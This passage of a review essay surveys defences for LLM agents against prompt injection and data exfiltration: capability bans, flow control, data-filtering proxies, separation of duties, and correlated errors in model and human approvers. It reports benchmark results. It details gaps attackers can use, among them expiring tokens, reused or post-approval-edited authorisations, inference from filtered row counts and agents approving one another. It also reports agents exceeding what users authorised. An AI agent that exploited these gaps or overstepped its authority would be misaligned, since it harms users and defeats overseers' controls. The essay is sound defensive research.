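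Noyan's design applies the ban before the agent starts work. It begins with the permissions allowed to the agent's department, then keeps only those that a classifier predicts the task will need. If a forbidden pair remains, it removes the permission for outside communication. The agent never receives that credential, so no injected instruction can make the agent use it. However, the classifier uses only the original request, so it can miss permissions that the agent needs later. For example, an agent that starts by reading a fault report may find that it also needs to read the code and run it.

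AgentCap decides whether to allow each tool call. The agent submits the tool name, arguments and purpose of the call. A policy engine then checks seven conditions, including that the new capability does not form a forbidden pair with one the agent already holds in the session. If all seven are met, the engine issues a signed token, which a separate gateway checks before passing on the call. In the example banking policy, a token for sending money covers one payment, expires after 30 seconds, and requires the agent to hold a token for reading the balance.

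Short-lived tokens may create a gap, because Suresh and Gao describe a ban on holding two capabilities at the same time. If an expired token no longer counts, an agent could read private data, wait half a minute, and then obtain a token to send it. Bob exploited the same gap when he moved from ordering to paying. To close this gap, the engine would have to count past capabilities too, as with Spera's gate.

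AgentCap also checks a policy before anyone uses it. For a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, its analyser classified all 28 pairs and found six prohibited. No permitted combination combined access to sensitive data with outside communication. But the analyser found that no agent could delete a customer, because the prerequisites for deletion conflicted with the exclusions. This could happen, for example, if an agent needed the right to read a customer's record before deleting it, but wasn't allowed to hold both rights together.

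Suresh and Gao corrected a similar mistake in a banking policy with 11 capabilities. The analyser then found that nine of the 55 pairs were prohibited and confirmed that all six of the policy's declared workflows were possible. These checks are exhaustive, so they establish which pairs the two policies allow. But they depend on correct labels for every tool, including less obvious outside channels like the one in EchoLeak.

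*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) can let an agent have two tools but forbid a particular sequence of calls. It uses policies written in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver works out what follows from stated facts and rules. For example, a rule can deny any tool that both runs shell commands and uses the network.

In the main ToolGuardian example, one tool reads a company database and another updates projects on GitHub. ToolGuardian allows the agent to have both tools. If the agent reads database records and then tries to update a GitHub project, ToolGuardian blocks the update because it could carry the records outside the company. A ban on holding both tools would also stop an agent that updated the project first and read the database afterwards, although that order can't leak the records. ToolGuardian's sequence rule is a version of Schneider's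 "never send after reading".

### Tests on constructed cases

Noyan hasn't yet tested whether the design stops attacks. The paper provides 600 synthetic requests from employees of the fictional company, and a language model labelled each with the permissions it needs out of a possible 15. A reviewer independently relabelled 60 requests and disagreed with the model on 20. On a second look, the reviewer attributed ten of the disagreements to human error and eight to the model, and left two undecided. Both the reviewer and the model evidently had difficulty working out the minimum permissions for a task.

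The labels were deliberately assigned without regard to the forbidden pairs. Counting the requests that need a forbidden pair would therefore estimate how much work the ban would block, but Noyan doesn't report that count. Noyan acknowledges that the ban could disrupt legitimate work, such as reading the database and then calling a web address inside the company.

Ravindran and Deochake tested ToolGuardian on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single action and eight with several steps. No live agent chose any of the actions. ToolGuardian classified all 20 scenarios correctly, but the researchers had designed the scenarios and the rules together, so this result mainly confirms that the rules work as intended. In a more informative test, they removed the rules about combinations from a version written in ordinary code. That version still judged the 12 single actions correctly but allowed four unsafe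 workflows.

They also tested which of eight benign and eight malicious tools ToolGuardian would admit. Using descriptions, system calls and trial runs, it rejected six malicious tools and restricted the other two. It rejected no benign tools but restricted all eight. When it also analysed the source code, it rejected a seventh malicious tool and two benign ones, and the other six benign tools remained restricted. One of the rejected benign tools controls a terminal, which requires the same powers that would make a malicious tool dangerous.

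In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for coding agents refuses any action that would complete a "toxic combination" of sensitive data with either network access or the ability to run arbitrary programs. The monitor labels files as well as agents, so two agents can't easily split the combination between them. For example, if one agent reads a secret and writes an encoded copy into a notes file, a second agent that reads the file inherits its label and can no longer send anything out.

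Hegelich and colleagues wrote 12 attacks and 12 ordinary programming workflows, each with five steps, and ran them through three policies.

| Policy | Attacks blocked | Ordinary workflows refused |
|---|---|---|
| Check each action separately | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Lock the agent after it reads outsiders' text or a sensitive file | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Track trust and sensitivity with separate labels | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

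One attack that the first policy missed uses a pair of capabilities that Meta's rule allows. The agent reads an issue containing injected instructions, then runs a shell command that its policy permits. The attack needs no private data. The lock stops this attack, but it also stops the agent from editing code or running tests after reading a bug report, which is much of what people want a coding agent to do.

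With separate labels, an agent can read an issue, summarise it, edit the code and run tests offline, but it can't run arbitrary commands or use the network. Summarising the issue changes the label from "untrusted" to "derived", which allows more actions. If an injected instruction survived in the summary, the agent could follow it with fewer restrictions than before, for instance by adding a subtle flaw to the code.

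The absence of refusals is also weak evidence. With only 12 workflows, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the refusal rate extends to 26 per cent, and the cases were prepared tool calls, with no live agent under attack. The formal argument that agents can't leak a secret through shared files is supported only by proof sketches, which assume that every channel passes through the monitor.

In a larger test of 132 single-step attacks, the monitor initially blocked 124. The authors then added five rules based on the attacks it had missed, and it blocked all 132. Because those rules were tuned to the test, the first figure is a better guide to how the monitor would handle attacks the authors hadn't seen.

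### Tests with live models

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, on two public prompt-injection benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 949 cases that combine a task with an attack. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks. The table gives results with and without AgentCap.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Loss of completed tasks without an attack |
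|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

Under the policies, agents completed three fewer of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with GPT-4o and seven fewer with GPT-5.4. Suresh and Gao fixed their AgentDojo policies before the runs and included no rules against particular attack texts. However, they could read the descriptions of the users' tasks while writing the policies. Losses could be higher in practice because an operator rarely has a complete list of what people will ask for. Each test ran only once, against the benchmarks' own attacks, so an attacker who had studied the policy might do better.

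Some attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only tried to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a tool argument that the policy didn't protect, or put a value in a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

The results don't show how much the ban on combinations contributed, because AgentCap also checks where important arguments came from. If an injected transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker, the recipient appears only in untrusted text, so AgentCap blocks the payment. It would allow the same payment if the user had named the recipient. This check alone could stop many attacks. Suresh and Gao test the combination rule by itself in only one small scenario, where it blocked both forbidden combinations tried. Running AgentDojo again with only that rule switched off would give a much better estimate of its contribution.

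A mistaken refusal can also block later calls. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 by default. Each refusal cuts the score by 30 per cent, and each normal result raises it by 1 per cent of the gap between the score and 1. The example banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. One refusal lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and by these formulas the agent then needs 79 normal results before it can send money again.

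### Controlling the flow instead

Information-flow control labels data and restricts where it may go, instead of restricting who holds which permission. An agent can therefore have all three parts of the trifecta, as long as private data doesn't reach an outsider. Suresh and Gao place the recent systems CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS in this family. According to Hegelich and colleagues, CaMeL takes its sequence of steps from trusted input, so text the agent retrieves can't change those steps. It also tags data and checks the tags before a tool call sends the data anywhere.

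Suppose a clerk asks an agent to read a supplier's emailed invoice, compare it with the company's order, record any difference for the finance team, and tell the supplier that the invoice has arrived. The agent needs private data, text from outsiders and external email, so a ban on combining all three (the trifecta) would block the task. Noyan's ban on pairs would also remove external email if the order were in the database. Flow control would check each step separately.

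| Step | Who may see the data | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | The company and the supplier | Allow |
| Read the order | The company | Allow |
| Record the difference for finance | The company | Allow |
| Tell the supplier "We have received invoice 417" | The company and the supplier | Allow |
| Send the order to an address given in the invoice | The company | Refuse |

An attacker might inject the last step. The system refuses it because the order is not allowed to leave the company. It could also refuse because the address comes from untrusted text, as AgentCap does with the recipient of a payment.

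The acknowledgement is safe only if it doesn't depend on the order. If a model has read the order and then writes the email freely, it could encode a price in the wording, so the system would have to treat the whole email as private. A program can avoid this by putting the invoice number into a fixed sentence. It must also send the email whether or not the invoice matches the order, or the supplier could learn the result from whether the email arrives. If the clerk wants to tell the supplier about a difference, someone has to authorise releasing that figure.

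Whether the email can be sent depends heavily on how finely the system applies its labels. In the monitor for coding agents, a label covers the agent's whole session, so once the agent had read a sensitive order, the monitor would block the acknowledgement email unless someone approved a release. On this task, the monitor would behave like a history-based ban. Only a system that labelled individual values could allow the email without such approval.

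Another approach is to keep private data from reaching the agent. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy between an agent and its tools that can remove records or fields, mask values, or refuse a call. In the invoice example, it could let the agent see the quantity ordered but not the company's internal notes. The data's owner sets the limits, and a policy for a particular agent can only tighten them. The authors, who work for the software company Redpanda Data, prove this for a mathematical model of the proxy under stated conditions.

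Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with four language models and mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent, a protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the proxy reduced the failure rate from 57.6 to 0.2 per cent. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent, but agents without the proxy had often exposed protected data while completing a task. The proxy raised the share of tasks completed safely by 21.8 percentage points.

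Filtering didn't prevent every leak. Four answers contained a protected value that the agent had inferred but never received. In another trial, the agent inferred protected information from the number of rows a filtered search returned. An agent could find a hidden salary this way by asking how many employees earn more than 50,000, then 60,000, and so on.

### Where the results can be compared

The AgentCap paper also reports results for Progent, a system in which a language model writes a policy for each task, on the same 949 AgentDojo cases. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.0 per cent of tasks without an attack and 59.6 per cent under attack, compared with 78.4 and 74.9 per cent for AgentCap. More attacks succeeded against Progent than against AgentCap. Suresh and Gao attribute the lost tasks to Progent's policies, which often allow only the argument values that the model predicted. This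 comparison doesn't show whether bans or flow control work better, because Progent isn't a flow-control system and AgentCap itself tracks where arguments come from.

The closest comparison of the two approaches is between the lock and the separate labels for coding agents. Both policies blocked every attack, but the lock refused ten more workflows than the labels did. That result favours tracking data, but the same authors wrote both policies and all 24 cases, and the lock was stricter than a ban on the trifecta. It blocked an agent that had read one public bug report and had no private data.

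The failure rates from different papers measure different things. AgentCap's rate of zero means that no agent carried out the attacker's action, while the 0.2 per cent for Redpanda's proxy also counts trials where protected data reached the agent, even if the agent did nothing with it.

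## Experiments that split proposal, approval and execution

Separation of duty can allow a task rather than block it, as long as different parties carry out its parts. For an agent, these parts are usually proposing an action, approving it and executing it.

### A planner, a gate, an executor and an auditor

Qishuai Jing, an independent researcher, tested this division in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate checks it against 17 written rules and allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person for approval. An executor checks the approval and carries out the action, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate is an ordinary program, so its decision doesn't depend on which language model proposed the action.

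The test had 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a dangerous operation past the checks, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight variants of the system. The last adds an operating-system sandbox, which limits the files a program can change regardless of the gate's result. The table shows five of the variants, with attack rates for the 117 attempts that could have run.

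| Variant | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that reads the command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, and the executor rechecks the file | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside the sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The drop from 30.8 to 7.7 per cent came from the sandbox, since the last two variants are otherwise identical. A sandbox restricts the executor without involving a second party in the decision, so this part of the improvement isn't evidence for separation of duty. The gate allowed all 54 normal tasks, but the sandbox refused six because it permits changes in fewer folders. Jing's raw count was eleven, but five of those tasks only read files, which the real sandbox allows.

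The sandbox figures come from a simulation. When Jing ran some of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could test it had an effect. That rate, 7.6 per cent, is almost the same as the simulated one, but the match may be luck, because those 5 included none of the five attacks that the simulation predicted would succeed. A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox works. Of 88 attacks run with and without it, 45 got through only when it was off.

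No person took part in the experiment. When the gate required human approval, Jing counted the action as executed, pessimistically assuming that the agent would approve its own request. This may explain why the full system let through a higher share of the openly dangerous operations (23 per cent) than of the disguised ones. The experiment tests a division of duties between an agent and a set of rules, so it doesn't show how much a human approver would add.

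Jing also tested whether telling a model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous could replace a gate. Three models judged 150 of the cases five times each and permitted 78.1 per cent of the dangerous operations. This figure seems to include requests for approval, which Jing again counts as permission. One model asked for approval in about a third of all its answers, yet it is counted as having permitted every dangerous operation. The figure therefore probably overstates how often the models ignored the instruction. The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers agreeing in only 49 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

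The auditor can report an action only after it has happened, and only if the log is complete. Before Jing added a lock, the log lost 31 per cent of its records when eight processes wrote to it at once. Jing worked alone on a single Windows machine and left out collusion between agents, arguably the main threat to any such division of duties.

### What an approval has to cover

Suppose a person approves a script that deletes temporary files, and the agent edits the script before it runs. The log still lists the script as approved, but nobody has approved what it now does. Jing's first version had this flaw because approval covered only the request, not the file. In a live test, two of seven attempts to change a file after approval deleted a decoy file.

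The remedy is to store a hash of the file with the approval. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file's exact bytes, so it changes if the file does. The executor recomputes the hash just before running the file and refuses to run it if the hashes differ. After the fix, none of the seven attempts ran. Across the 31 cases of misused approvals, adding the executor's check raised the share of changes blocked from 61.3 to 90.3 per cent.

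An approval should also expire after one use, or an agent approved to pay a supplier once could pay ten times. An early version of the system blocked only 77.8 per cent of attempts to reuse an approval. Making each approval valid for one use raised this to 100 per cent. The flaw did not show up in the log, and Jing found it only by reusing an approval.

Single-use approval doesn't suit every task. In *L3M*, a person can approve a build recipe (the list of commands that turns source code into a program), and the approval lasts until someone changes the recipe or the scripts it calls. Developers may run the same build many times a day, so asking for approval each time would achieve little. The agent can't add its own arguments to an approved recipe, which stops it from redirecting the commands. A payment would need single-use approval because repeating it does new harm.

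Even the exact text of a command may not determine what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files. What it deletes depends on another file in the project, so an approver who reads only the command can't tell whether it will remove temporary files or all the source code.

The Caper system saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command in a container with no network access, and records what happens. A separate language model then reads a short report of the effects and compares them with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why. The model reviews the same change that Caper will keep or discard, and nobody can alter it between the review and that decision. This works only for effects that Caper can undo, which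 is why the container has no network access.

On 682 tasks from a public benchmark, Caper reduced harmful outcomes to 6.7 per cent, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 per cent for six existing systems. Wu and colleagues also built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file. Caper failed to prevent harm in 7.8 per cent of them, and the other systems failed in at least 35.3 per cent. Caper blocked only 1 per cent of matching tasks with a harmless tool. The 102 tasks are variations on 13 projects, so they provide less evidence than 102 independent tasks would.

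### Writing without running, reading without sending

*L3M* separates writing a program from running it, and reading private data from sending it. Its designers wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, and proved that some of the separations hold. Others are optional patterns that an operator can set up.

| Division | Status |
|---|---|
| An agent can't grant permissions to itself | Built in and proved, for the records that agents can write |
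| A new agent gets no more authority than its parent may pass on | Built in and proved, for the moment of creation |
| In a container build, no step has network access once one has seen private files | Proved for the plan, assuming that the container software follows it |
| One agent builds a program and another runs it | Optional |
| One agent reads private data and another searches the web | Optional |
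| A temporary agent reads outsiders' text for the main agent | Optional |

The proofs for L3M cover individual checks, and its designers argue informally that the checks work together. An agent with an unrestricted command line is outside the proofs and could change its own permissions. L3M also doesn't prevent an operator from giving one agent both the private source code and open network access.

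The optional pattern for research uses two agents that communicate only by mail. One can read a company's private source code but has no network access. The other can search the web but can't see the code. An attacker who controlled the researcher could learn only what the private agent had written to it. If those messages total a fixed k bytes, and the agents have no other way to communicate, then

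I(S; E) ≤ 8k bits,

where S is the private source, E is everything the researcher sends out, and I measures how much E reveals about S. The limit holds however many searches the researcher makes. With 64 bytes it is 512 bits, a tiny part of most programs but enough for two 256-bit encryption keys. The division therefore protects a large body of code much better than it protects a password.

A similar pattern limits the main agent's input. A temporary agent with no permissions reads a web page and answers a question with "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the main agent receives only that word. Instructions hidden in the page can't reach the main agent, but they can still cause a wrong answer, which is enough for an attacker to get a refund if "yes" triggers one.

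The tests of L3M measured what an agent loses when its authority is divided. They did not test whether the divisions stop attacks, so the argument that L3M is safe depends on its proofs and their assumptions.

### Is a second agent a second person?

Classical separation of duty and *AuthorityLens* both count parties. This is useful if the parties usually make different mistakes, or if a dishonest party has to persuade another to take part. Two models that tend to be wrong about the same things provide less protection than two independent parties would.

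*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with one-third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even if different companies had made them. Replacing two weak models with two strong ones may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones more alike.

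They also found that when one model grades another, it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it makes the same mistake. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. An approving agent could pass a bad proposal for the same reason, without intending to collude.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later reported similar results. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so giving every model a veto would have stopped nearly all the shared mistakes. But it would also have blocked many correct answers, because a single mistaken model could veto them.

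Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent voters a panel of models is worth. The formula is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. For nine judges from seven model families, φ was 0.391 on the main set of questions, so the panel was worth 9/4.128, or about 2.2 independent judges. At this correlation, no panel could be worth more than about 2.6, however many judges it had. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

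A two-party rule is different from a vote because either party can stop the action. Suppose two models each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1 per cent. With a correlation of 0.391, both would miss

0.1² + 0.391 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045,

or 4.5 per cent. The second model still more than halves the misses, but it doesn't cut them by the factor of ten that independence would give.

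This calculation uses a correlation measured on questions about the meaning of sentences. Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for work such as code review. It could also be higher under attack, since nobody in these studies was trying to fool the models. People aren't fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human judges were equivalent to four to six independent ones, about twice as many as the model panels.

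### Agents that approve one another

Two agents can satisfy a two-party rule by approving each other's requests. A system could forbid reciprocal approval, but that wouldn't help if every available approver were as willing to cooperate as the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Delegation can also make an unauthorised request look authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the main agent gives a task to a helper, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message. A reviewer that sees only the helper's side would mistake the task for the user's request. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user wrote. A second check covers the helper's actions when it finishes, but by then the system can only add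 a warning.

### Different models, different information

Using models from different companies did little to reduce correlated errors in Kohli's tests. The average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the panel's value fell to that of 1.9 independent judges.

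Giving the approver different information may help more. The model that reviews actions in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer, and an instruction hidden in a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. This gives some of the protection that separation of duty is meant to provide, even if the same text would mislead both models. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer also caught fewer unauthorised actions when it was given the explanations and the material. However, without them it can't always determine where a detail came from, such as the name of a job that the agent is trying to cancel.

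Caper instead gives the approver more information by including a record of what the command did. The approver can then compare the request with the result, as Clark and Wilson's worker at the loading dock compares what was requested with what arrived. But the approver also sees part of the agent's history, including tool output, so injected text could still reach it. Caper's designers tell the approver not to follow such text, which protects it less than keeping the text away would.

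The Claude Code reviewer blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier consent as covering it. For instance, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hadn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

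A deterministic checker like Jing's gate avoids some of these problems. It gives the same answer to the same input, and the agent can't argue it into a different answer or edit its rules. But it covers only the cases its author anticipated. A rule can forbid deleting files outside a folder, but it's hard to write one that detects whether the user wanted to keep a file inside it. The second party is in effect the person who wrote the rules, who decided without seeing the request.

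### Human approval and its fatigue

A human approver is less likely to share a model's mistakes, but may not read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To test attention directly, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command.

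| | Reviewing model blocked it | Reviewing model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the model caught 89 per cent. The share that testers blocked fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The four numbers give a correlation of about 0.09 between the two parties' mistakes, much lower than the 0.39 between Kohli's models, so by this measure the human testers were close to an independent second party. But adding them to the model would have caught only six more commands, or 0.6 per cent of the total, because they rarely rejected any.

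Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. That doesn't easily explain the decline over a session, since the projects weren't theirs at the start either. Users seem to pay more attention to some requests than others. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People may find plans easier to judge than commands, but they may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach.

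One response to fatigue is to ask people less often. In L3M, a reviewing model examines risky calls and discusses any objection with the agent, and a person decides only if the two still disagree. In tests on 37 programming tasks, 2.4 per cent of reviewed calls needed a person's decision. The researchers had set that decision in advance, so the tests don't show how well a person would have decided. Review increased the number of model calls by about 85 per cent, with no clear effect on how many tasks the agent completed.

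This arrangement depends on the two models disagreeing. If both wrongly consider a call safe, no person sees it, and correlated errors make that more likely. By default, L3M uses a smaller model as the reviewer, or the agent's own model if the operator hasn't set up a smaller one. Its designers call this review "defence in depth, not a boundary" and rely on limited permissions to contain the damage.
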